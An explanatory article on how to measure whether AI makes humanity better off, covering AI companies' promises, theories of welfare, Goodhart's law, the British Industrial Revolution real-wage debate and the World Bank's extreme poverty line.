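# Measuring whether AI leaves humanity better off

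## What "better off" means and how a measure of it can be tested

Measuring whether artificial intelligence (AI) leaves humanity better off draws on economics, statistics and moral philosophy. It requires deciding what makes a person's life go well, which philosophers call welfare or well-being, and then finding a measure that tracks it, such as wages, lifespan, poverty rates or survey answers. Historians have faced the same problem with earlier technologies, and still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution raised British workers' living standards in its first decades. The problem matters for AI now because the companies building it justify their work by its benefit to everyone, and the head of one of them has put figures on that benefit.

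### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, "benefits all of humanity". In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) added a principle of "universal prosperity", a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. The company removed the language about safety from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states its purpose in its legal charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

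Nobody could check either statement against data, since neither company names a quantity or a date. But OpenAI's version includes the word "all", so a rise in the average would not satisfy it if a large minority lost out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was far more specific in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He set a threshold he called "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He then guessed what the following five to ten years might bring if things went well. Two of his guesses concern quantities that statisticians already measure. The first is that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. Life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and Amodei thought AI could compress a century of progress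 in biology into a decade. The second is that developing economies might grow by 20% a year, which he called a dream scenario that would not happen by default.

Amodei put output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year and wrote that 20% annual growth would bring it to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years. The 20% would also have to be growth per person, because the region's population rises by more than 2% a year.

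In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if the gains from increasing computing power continue for only another year or two. That would put its arrival in 2027 or 2028, and his forecasts would fall due between 2032 and 2038. In August he conceded that the strongest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that they have not kept their promises, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. In a November video for prospective shareholders, he listed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He then said they will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as transcribed by the blogger Manton Reece (2026) in *Disease relics*. He was more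 careful in the 2024 essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and listed heart disease among the conditions for which treatment would improve.

The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026), an anonymous website, already scores 18 of the essay's predictions from 0 to 100. At the end of November 2026, lifespan stood at 10 and economic growth at 5. The site's operator describes the scores as judgement, not measurement, and it is hard to see what a 10 for lifespan could mean. If it meant a tenth of the way from today's world average of about 73 years to 150, people would be living nearly eight years longer, and nothing like that has happened.

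### Three accounts of welfare

How much a lifespan of 150 years would benefit someone depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for someone, as distinct from what is good only as a means. Wealth is the stock example of a mere means, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses it too. This complicates measuring welfare, because many of the longest and best data series are about money.

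In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted accounts of what makes someone better off into three families. His scheme is now standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

Hedonists hold that only experiences count, so the best life is the happiest one. A hedonist would ask people how they feel, preferably many times a day, and would care about rates of depression and chronic pain. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that would give people any pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they care about something besides how life feels.

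Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists mostly work with a version of this, satisfied preferences, because people reveal some of their preferences when they spend money. On this view, two reasonable measures are income, which lets people get more of what they want, and the payment a person would accept to give something up. The weakness of this view is that people want things that are bad for them, so a product that was very good at creating a craving for itself would score well.

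An objective list theorist says that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This account leads to measures such as life expectancy, literacy rates and indices that combine them. There is no agreed way to choose the items on the list or decide how much weight each one gets.

When a hungry family gets enough to eat, the choice of account hardly matters, because the family feels better, has what it wanted and is healthier. The accounts diverge for people who already have the basics, as many chatbot users do, so the philosophical dispute is harder to set aside for AI than it was for clean water. Most objective lists count decades of extra life as a good, while a hedonist values them according to how they feel. OpenAI's policy agenda combines all three accounts in one sentence, which calls for AI to help people achieve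 their goals, learn more and be happier but gives no guidance for when these aims conflict.

### Money, prices and averages

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP and wages are measured in money, whose purchasing power changes as prices change. To remove the effect of price changes, economists divide them by a deflator, a price index. They call the results real GDP and real wages.

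Adjusting for inflation with a different price index can reverse a finding. Suppose a worker's pay rises by 50% while prices in general rise by 40%. The real wage is up by about 7%. But if the worker spends nearly everything on food and rent, and their prices have risen by 60%, the new pay buys about 6% less than the old pay did.

Comparing countries raises a similar difficulty, because a dollar buys more in Lagos than in New York, where rents and local services cost more. Amodei's $2,000 for sub-Saharan Africa uses market exchange rates, which don't account for this. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that corrects for the difference by equalising what money buys in each country. At PPP, output per person in the region is more than twice as high.

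Mean income can also rise when most households gain nothing. Suppose ten households each have an income of $30,000, and one household's income rises to $330,000. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of households, doubles to $60,000. The median, the income of the household in the middle, stays at $30,000. In *Beyond GDP*, a piece for the World Economic Forum, Richard Samans notes that people judge an economy by their own household's standard of living. He writes that living standards rise with GDP over time, but not in lockstep, and that the link tends to weaken as countries grow richer. Samans expects AI to raise national income and worsen inequality, which would widen the gap between the mean and the median.

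### Four tests of a measure

Four properties decide how much a measure can tell anyone about AI: validity, comparability, attribution and resistance to gaming.

A measure is valid if it rises when people's lives go better and falls when they go worse. The number of hours people spend with chatbots would fail this test, because it would rise whether people were learning a great deal from them or were unable to stop using them.

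A measure is comparable if it means the same thing in different decades and countries. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution requires figures for 1800 that can sensibly be compared with figures for 2030, and these are scarce. Two people with a professional interest in AI ran into this problem when they tried to infer welfare from long-run historical data.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, examined the question in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, a 2021 series of posts. He checked the charts that Steven Pinker used in *Enlightenment Now* to show that life has improved, and only 6 of the 73 began before 1700. For the industrial era, Karnofsky then listed 16 aspects of life, from hunger to job satisfaction, and looked for data on each. He deliberately mixed the three accounts of welfare because he found each unsatisfactory alone. Poverty,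 hunger and physical health had improved consistently over roughly two centuries. Mental health looked mostly flat on limited data, and deaths from substance abuse had risen since 1990. He found no good data over time on job satisfaction or a sense of meaning.

Karnofsky also drew a single curve of the quality of human life since prehistory. It mostly tracks world income per person on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts the same. He added a bonus for the nomadic, egalitarian life of early foragers, which he treated as equivalent to quadrupling their income and admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The curve's validity therefore depends on how well income measures quality of life and on his estimate of the bonus.

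Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar attempt in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017). He used life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies and a score for war-making capacity. The last stood in for technological power, but it is an odd measure of whether people are better off, since a country can raise it by building bombs. Taken together, the measures turn sharply for the better between about 1800 and 1870. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on how people felt or on their social lives, and he was not sure that happiness had improved as dramatically as the rest.

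Karnofsky thinks life probably got worse when farming began, that nobody knows much about the millennia in between, and that it got rapidly better after industrialisation. He does not think a few hundred years of improvement support the belief that more technology reliably makes life better, so we cannot tell from history what AI will do.

### Better off than before, or better off than without AI

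The third test, attribution, is whether anyone can trace a change in the measure to AI. Whether people are better off than they used to be is a different question from whether they are better off than they would have been without AI, though the two are easy to confuse.

Cancer death rates illustrate the difference between improvement over time and improvement caused by AI. Amodei notes that they have been dropping by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued for ten more years with no help from AI, the rate would end up 18% lower. A company that credited AI with an 18% fall by 2036 would be mistaking the existing trend for an effect of AI. A war or recession could also hide a benefit from AI, if living standards fell but would have fallen further without it. And people could be better off in 2036 than in 2026 but worse off than they would have been without AI, for instance if medicine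 went on improving while automation held down pay.

Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, using methods that a later section describes. Timing also makes AI's effect harder to measure. The IWB Blog summarises work by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT, who argue that past technologies raised welfare only once societies had added "complements", such as roads, traffic laws and driver training for the car. After electricity arrived in the early 1880s, productivity growth took about forty years to pick up, because factories first had to rebuild around electric motors. Measured productivity often falls during this kind of transition. Researchers who measure AI's effect early could therefore underestimate it, while those who measure it late would credit AI with gains that owe a good deal to schools, laws and public investment.

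### Measures as targets

The last test is whether a measure still works once someone has a reason to push it up. The risk that it won't is best known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found a fairly stable statistical relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates, and hoped to use it to steer the economy. After a 1971 reform let banks compete more freely for deposits, the money stock grew much faster than that relation implied. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

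The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related law at about the same time, from evaluations of social programmes. He wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains on tests taught the pupils the answers to the test questions.

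The two laws describe different failures. In Goodhart's example, the relation broke because banks and their customers behaved differently under the new rules, though nobody cheated. In Campbell's, people with money at stake worked to raise the number itself, and the children's education suffered. Both can happen with AI. In his essay, Amodei asks for markers of ageing in the body that are "non-Goodhart-able", because a drug could shift a blood test without lengthening anyone's life. Computer scientists have proved results about systems that optimise a stand-in for their real goal, and these matter most where developers train AI models on a welfare score.

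The companies' own reporting has the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs Anthropic, such a company must give its stockholders a statement on its progress at least every two years. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use anyone else's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Stockholders can sue over the balance between profit and benefit only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

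Barbara Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought this left Anthropic wide leeway. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. A board in this position could report success without falsifying anything, by adopting whichever standard the company happened to do well on and changing it two years later.

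## Real wages in the British Industrial Revolution

Wages are one of the oldest measures of whether a new technology made ordinary people better off. When economists discuss AI, the precedent they cite most often is Britain between about 1760 and 1850. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) gives two examples from 2019, Carl Frey's book *The Technology Trap* and a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Both treat the period as a warning, arguing that workers waited decades to benefit from the new machines while their share of national income fell.

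The warning relies on figures Frey used, which show British output per worker rising by 46% and real wages by 12% between 1780 and 1840. Economists have since revised the output figure downwards, and there are several competing estimates of real wage growth.

### Four estimates of the same wages

Economists call a real wage a consumption wage when its price index covers what workers buy, such as food, rent, fuel and clothing. It is the right wage for judging how well workers lived.

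The 12% comes from *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), in which Charles Feinstein built new series for the earnings of male and female manual workers and for their cost of living. After adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen kept Feinstein's money earnings but divided them by his own price index, from *Pessimism Preserved* (2007).

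Gregory Clark (2010), the leading optimist, found in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* that real wages grew faster than output per person and that, until recently, unskilled workers gained the most from modern growth. In *Unreal wages*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2018) used the pay of men hired by the year and reached a conclusion between those of the optimists and the pessimists.

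| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages: Feinstein | 12% | New series for manual earnings and living costs |
| Real wages: Allen, *Pessimism Preserved* | 18% | Feinstein's earnings, different prices |
| Real wages: Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Annual contracts in place of day rates |
| Real wages: Clark | 46.5% | A new consumer price index |
| Output per worker, original figure | 46% | |
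| Output per worker, revised | 38–39% | |

Allen derived the original output figure in *Engels' pause* (2009) from earlier work by Crafts and Knick Harley and by Feinstein. Crafts recalculated it by the same method and got 39%. He got 38.4% when he switched to newer annual GDP estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues.

Output grew by 39%. Wages grew far less than that in Feinstein's and Allen's estimates, nearly as much in Humphries and Weisdorf's, and more in Clark's. Anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution as a warning or a reassurance about AI is therefore relying on some of these estimates over others.

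### Prices, working days and missing earners

The price basket explains much of the gap between Clark and the pessimists. Allen attributes Clark's result on wages to Clark's new consumer price index. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen reviewed the sources behind Clark's index and Feinstein's, and judged that some of Clark's changes improved the index but many others made it worse. He then built a third index from what he judged to be the best parts of each, and it came out much closer to Feinstein's.

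Even the choice of rent data can affect the results. Clark used rents from new lettings, while Feinstein used the assessed value of all property. When prices rise quickly, as they did during the Napoleonic Wars, rents on new lettings go up before average rents do. Both series rise by almost the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but Clark's rises earlier, so the choice of series affects any comparison that begins or ends between those years. Allen says his own conclusion would be weaker with Clark's prices but would still hold, because Clark's real wages also pause.

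Historians also disagree about how many days people worked. Much of the surviving evidence is day rates, which historians have usually converted into yearly incomes by assuming a working year of 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf think this assumption is badly wrong. They cite scattered evidence of working years as short as 165 days in the Middle Ages and as long as 330 days during the Industrial Revolution.

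To avoid guessing how many days a year men worked, Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to unskilled men on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the cost of Allen's fixed "respectability basket". The basket contains 2,500 calories of food and drink a day, plus linen, lighting, fuel and an allowance for rent. Where they found employers who had paid cash in place of board, the sums roughly matched the basket's cost.

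They then assumed that men could move between daily and annual work, so a day labourer would work as many days as it took to earn what an annual servant earned. Dividing yearly pay by the day rate gives the length of the working year, which came out at under 150 days in the medieval period and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. If switching was harder than they assumed, these estimates would be inaccurate.

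A longer working year raises income without necessarily raising welfare. If a labourer's real day rate stays the same but he works 320 days a year instead of 250, his annual income rises by 28% and he has 70 fewer days to himself. Humphries and Weisdorf favour the historian Jan de Vries's idea of an "industrious revolution", in which people chose to work more because there were new goods to buy. They also mention changes in the law and a growing number of dependants. A man who works more because he has more dependants to support is not obviously better off.

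The 250-day problem weakens the pessimists' case less than one might expect. Crafts points out that Feinstein's series, and therefore Allen's, measures earnings, whereas using day rates requires assuming how many days people worked. He sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. But a longer working year also inflates output per worker. Allen did not adjust for this, and says that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from people working harder.

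The third difficulty is that a man's wage was seldom a family's whole income. By Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, an unskilled man could buy respectability baskets for himself and a wife only after about 1700, and for a couple with three children only in the nineteenth century. Before then, a family of that size needed another earner to reach that standard.

Women's earnings are hard to recover, and some long series assume them. *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* sets women's total earnings at 25% of men's in every year, because in the censuses of 1851 and 1861 about half as many women as men listed an occupation and their average wage was about half as high. A constant ratio would hide any change that came from factories drawing women into paid work or machines taking that work away.

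Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2022), in *Beyond the male breadwinner*, added the earnings of women and children and followed families through their life cycle, including those where the husband had died, deserted or could not find work. Small families with both parents present had high and rising living standards after 1700. Large or broken families depended on child labour and poor relief until about 1830. Including children's wages measures family income more accurately but makes it a worse guide to welfare, because sending a seven-year-old to work makes a family look richer.

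### Engels' pause

Allen accepts the pessimists' wage estimates and tries to explain them. He named the period of stagnant pay after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen contrasts the sixty years to 1840 with the next sixty, when output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

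He argues that the pause was part of how the growth happened, beginning with technology. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour, capital and land do not account for, sped up from 0.19% a year in 1760–1800 to 0.69% in 1800–1830. Better methods made each worker equivalent to more workers than before, so each needed more capital, not only mills and machines but also houses and streets in the towns they moved to.

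Employers could not easily replace capital with labour. Allen put the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2, which means that if capital becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, firms cut the capital they use per worker by only 2%. Capital therefore became scarce and earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits took a growing share of national income.

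Allen then considers who saved. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. As income moved towards profits, the country saved more, and investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-19th century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages then rose with productivity. On this account, wages could not have kept pace with productivity earlier, because capitalists would not have had the profits to pay for the investment.

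Allen put these steps into a mathematical model of the economy and ran it with parts removed. Without faster productivity growth, neither output nor inequality changed. Without population growth, wages kept up with output almost throughout, because the country had fewer new workers to equip. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole cause. The model also reproduces the pause without bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars or the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept food expensive until 1846), which Allen takes as a sign that they were incidental.

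His inputs put labour's share of income at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the model can explain why the share fell when it did, but it is not evidence that the share fell. He regards the fit as independent support because he gave the model no data on how income was divided in the years between.

### Crafts's reply

Crafts argues that it didn't. Labour's share is the total wage bill divided by the value of everything the economy produces:

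labour's share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

Here *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of output and *Y* real GDP. The share rises when *w*/*p* grows faster than output per worker, *Y*/*L*, and falls when it grows more slowly. Given the share in a starting year 0, the share in a later year *t* is:

LSₜ = LS₀ × [(*w*/*p*)ₜ / (*w*/*p*)₀] ÷ [(*Y*/*L*)ₜ / (*Y*/*L*)₀]

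The *p* in this formula has to be the GDP deflator, which covers the prices of what the country produces. Dividing money pay by it gives a product wage, which measures what labour costs employers in terms of the goods they sell.

In an invented example, money wages rise by 50%, the prices workers pay rise by 27%, and the prices of what the economy produces rise by 10%. The consumption wage then rises by 18% (1.50 / 1.27 = 1.18) and the product wage by 36% (1.50 / 1.10 = 1.36). If output per worker also rose by 36%, labour's share would stay the same. An economist who mistakenly put the consumption wage into the formula would find the share falling from, say, 60% to 52%, only because food had become more expensive relative to cloth.

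Crafts thinks something like this happened to Allen, who had no annual GDP deflator for the period and had to use consumption earnings. British workers spent their wages on things that did not get cheaper as quickly as the country's manufactures. The price of cotton textiles was falling rapidly, and British export prices fell by 44% relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. Crafts divided the same money wages by the GDP deflator from Broadberry and colleagues, starting from Allen's figure for 1800.

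Between 1800 and 1840 the product wage rose by 34% and output per worker by 26%. Multiplying 55.8% by 1.34 and dividing by 1.26 gives Crafts's figure of 59.2%, allowing for rounding. The table shows his series alongside Allen's and Clark's.

| Labour's share of national income | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
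| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The wage and output levels that Crafts prints for 1860 imply a labour share of about 62%, a small discrepancy that doesn't weaken his argument. On his figures, capital's share still rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but it was land's share that fell, from 21.8% to 8.5%. He describes this as a transfer from old money to new. He places any pause in labour's share in the late eighteenth century, when the share fell by about five points.

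Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share in current prices, which needs no deflator. On this measure, it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The disagreement then depends on the money value of national output, for which Allen used a revised version of figures published in the 1960s and Crafts in effect used those of Broadberry and colleagues. The evidence favours Crafts here, partly because of Allen's own later work. In 2019, Allen used contemporary tables of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned to estimate that labour's share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Robin Matthews and colleagues put it at 57.8% in 1856.

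None of this raises anybody's living standard. Crafts kept Allen's consumption earnings, which rose 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose 44%. Workers could buy less of the extra output than their product wages suggest, and part of the gain went to whoever bought the cheap cotton, including customers abroad. The gap is still much smaller than in Frey's figures, where output grew 3.8 times as much as wages, compared with 1.6 times in Crafts's.

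The comparison also depends on the starting year. Between 1770 and 1840 product wages rose by 40%, a little less than output per worker. Between 1780 and 1840 they rose by 44%, more than the 38% rise in output per worker.

Averages also hide what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers did well at first because mechanical spinning gave them cheap yarn, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Labour's share could rise throughout because other people found work in new and often better-paid occupations.

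Crafts also considers what workers would have earned without industrialisation. By 1820 real consumption earnings had risen by only about 12% in fifty years, but the population was growing three times as fast as before 1770. Based on how wages had responded to population in earlier centuries, he estimates that the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% without industrialisation. This implies that workers in 1820 earned about 50% more than they otherwise would have. The estimate is fragile because industrialisation may itself have encouraged some of the population growth.

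He concludes that the period offers no precedent for fast labour-saving AI sharply reducing labour's share of income, because productivity grew slowly. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, and its largest effect came nearly a century after James Watt's patent of 1769. Britain's experience would also offer little reason to expect labour's share to hold up if AI raised output at anything like the 20% a year that Amodei imagines for poor countries.

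### Adding health, hours and inequality

Even if historians agreed on real wages, the figures would leave out how long people lived and how much they worked. Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Herman de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism*, used standard economic theory to combine wages, life expectancy, working time and inequality in England into one measure of welfare. They found that welfare fell in the late eighteenth century.

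Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, finds that real wages fell by almost 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. Life expectancy rose by five years, enough to make up for the lost purchasing power, but working hours lengthened and inequality grew, so welfare fell overall by about 0.3% a year. Between 1800 and 1850 wages grew, health stagnated, and hours and inequality stopped rising, so welfare rose by about 0.7% a year. Compounding the two rates leaves people roughly a quarter better off in 1850 than in 1760.

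Over the whole period, better health contributed more than better wages, which pay data alone would not show. GDP per head improved slightly even before 1800, and the composite's total gain is about a fifth smaller than that of GDP per head. After 1800 the composite rose faster, by 39% between 1800 and 1850 against 32% for GDP per head, according to the American think tank AIER.

Working time is probably the most useful addition. It rose 28%, from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours a year, so a worker whose annual pay rose by less than that earned less per hour. Gallardo Albarrán concedes that the measure leaves out schooling, pollution and the effect of factory discipline on daily life. He suspects that including them would not change his main conclusion that workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850.

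The composite still depends on disputed wage estimates. In Allen's series, which Crafts tabulates, real consumption earnings rise by 0.3% a year between 1770 and 1800, whereas in Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong's they fall by almost as much from 1760. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by a decade. But if wages rose at Allen's rate and the other components stayed the same, the composite would show welfare improving by about 0.3% a year before 1800 instead of declining.

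## The world's extreme poverty line

Crafts and Allen disagreed about British workers largely because they divided the same pay by different prices. A similar disagreement affects the best-known figure on world poverty. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, and the United Nations uses that count to track its goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030. Anyone asking whether AI was helping the world's poorest people would probably look at that count first.

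In its September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, and projected a rate of 9.8% for 2026. Its *Poverty* overview puts the 2026 number at 811 million, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990.

### How the World Bank counts the poor

To count the people in extreme poverty, the World Bank estimates what everyone in the world lives on and compares it with a poverty line. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains how the Bank arrives at the estimate and the line.

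The estimate begins with household surveys, in which national statisticians ask a sample of families what they earn or spend. The Bank holds more than 2,500 of these datasets, from 172 economies. Surveys in most poor countries measure spending, so "living on $3 a day" usually means consuming $3 worth of goods and services. The Bank converts the amounts from local currency into PPP dollars, using prices that statisticians collect in every country every few years, most recently for 2021. Because the surveys come from different years, it then adjusts each one to a common year using the growth in the country's national accounts. This adjustment assumes that everyone in a country gained or lost at the same rate.

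The World Bank bases its extreme poverty line on poor countries' own definitions of poverty. Governments set these in local currency and often vary them by region or family size, so the Bank infers a single daily amount for each country from its official poverty rate. Ethiopia's official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less that year, so the Bank uses $2.59 as Ethiopia's line. The lines for 23 low-income countries ranged from about $1.50 to $5, and the Bank rounded their median, $3.04, to $3.00.

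The World Bank's extreme poverty line is the median of the poverty lines set by 23 governments. The Bank did not base it on the cost of enough food and shelter. The line is very low, and the Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026) puts it at $675 a month in 2026 prices for a family of six, the typical size among the extremely poor.

### The change of June 2025

Until June 2025 the line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. US prices rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, so inflation alone would have raised it to $2.38. The new line of $3.00 is 26% higher than that.

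At the same time, the Bank added new surveys to its income data, including important ones for India, and switched to the 2021 PPP rates (World Bank, 2025). Both changes made the poor look better off. India's improved survey recorded much more consumption than the old one, and living costs in poor countries were lower under the new prices than the Bank had thought. The estimated income below which the poorest tenth of humanity falls rose by 16% after inflation.

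The two revisions moved the count in opposite directions. The previous estimate for 2024 was about 692 million people. The new income data would have lowered it to about 540 million if the line had only kept up with inflation, but the higher line raised it to 817 million. A reader who saw only the headline increase of 125 million would not know that the new data showed the poorest had more to live on than previously estimated.

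The line went up mainly because several countries near the median had raised their own lines. The World Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* reports that most of them had adopted better surveys, which now cover meals away from home, housing and mobile phone use, among other things. Families looked richer on the new questionnaires, so governments raised their lines to match. That is reasonable within one country, but people in a country that still uses an old questionnaire will now look poorer than they are, because better questionnaires elsewhere have pushed up the international line.

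The World Bank recalculates past years whenever it changes the line, so the revised figures still show the long-run decline. On the $3.00 line, extreme poverty fell from 43% in 1990 to 10% today. Nearly all recent news coverage describes a standstill. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a news summary of the Bank's latest flagship report, reports that the rate has not changed since 2019 and that 243 million more people would have escaped extreme poverty if the pace of 2000–13 had continued.

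Even when the poverty line stays fixed, the World Bank keeps revising its estimates for past years. It raised its estimate of the 2024 rate from 10.0% to 10.3% in September 2025 (World Bank, 2025) and to 10.4% the following March (World Bank, 2026). In September 2026 it cut the estimate to 10.1%, mainly because a new survey replaced an extrapolation for India. That cut removed 22.5 million people from the count and was as large as the improvement the Bank projects between 2024 and 2026. An AI system that lifted 20 million people out of poverty would therefore not stand out from the revisions.

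### A line based on the cost of necessities

PPP rates reflect prices across a whole economy, including airfares, sports cars and restaurant meals. The same number of PPP dollars may therefore buy enough food in one country but not in another. Robert Allen, whose wage series the previous section described, proposed pricing necessities directly.

His basic needs poverty line starts with the cheapest diet that keeps a person adequately fed, which he finds by linear programming, a method for minimising a cost subject to constraints. If food *i* has price *pᵢ* and contains *aᵢⱼ* units of nutrient *j*, the problem is to choose quantities *qᵢ* so as to

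minimise Σ *pᵢqᵢ* subject to Σ *aᵢⱼqᵢ* ≥ *Nⱼ* for every nutrient *j*

where *Nⱼ* is the daily requirement: 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein, 34 grams of fat, and some iron and vitamins. Allen then adds clothing, heating and three square metres of housing. For 2011 the total came to $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe, $3.19 in Egypt and $4.02 in France, all in PPP dollars. The Bank's line for that year's prices was $1.90 everywhere, which was too high for Zimbabwe and much too low for Egypt.

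Martin Ravallion, one of the economists behind the World Bank's original line, objected that a fixed basket overstates costs because poor people switch foods when prices change. Allen thought the effect was smaller than Ravallion believed, and linear programming accounts for it anyway by finding the cheapest diet at each set of prices. A World Bank commission chaired by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended the approach as an alternative or a complement to the existing line.

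Michail Moatsos (2021), in *Global extreme poverty*, extended the method to almost every country back to 1820. He used food prices that the International Labour Organization collected every October from 1924 to 2008. The lists had too few foods to price a diet with enough vitamins, so he found the cheapest diet with enough calories, protein and fat and scaled up its cost using ratios from Allen's results, first to cover vitamins and then to cover everything other than food. Where prices were missing, he assumed they had moved with the country's consumer price index.

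By this method, 76% of the world was extremely poor in 1820 and 10% in 2018. The number of extremely poor people was about 760 million in both years, with a peak of 2 billion in 1995. The $1.90 line gives 79% for 1820, so the two methods show similar results over the two centuries.

Two estimates of global poverty, both based on basic needs lines, differ on how much it fell after 1980. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan put the poverty rate at around 17% in 2011, less than six percentage points lower than in 1980. The number of poor people rose from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion over those years. Moatsos's earlier global series shows a much steeper fall, from just under 40% in 1977 to under 20% by 2005. The main difference between the two estimates is how they treat China.

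### China in the 1980s

On the World Bank's old $1.90 line, China's poverty rate fell from 88% in 1981 to almost zero by 2018. *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel, 2023) uses the basic needs line, on which China's rate averaged only 5.6% between 1981 and 1990, compared with 51% in India, 36.5% in Indonesia and 29.5% in Brazil. China's rate on this line then rose to 68% in 1995, while the country was freeing its prices, and fell to about 5% by 2018.

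They attribute this to the Chinese state keeping necessities cheap. In 1980 it set or guided nearly all retail prices, keeping them low for food, cloth and housing and higher for luxuries. Most urban families spent 1–3% of their income on rent. The basic basket cost the equivalent of $0.35 a day in 1990 and $2.70 in 1995, after the government had removed the controls. Someone with a steady $1.50 a day could have bought four baskets in 1990 but only a little over half of one in 1995.

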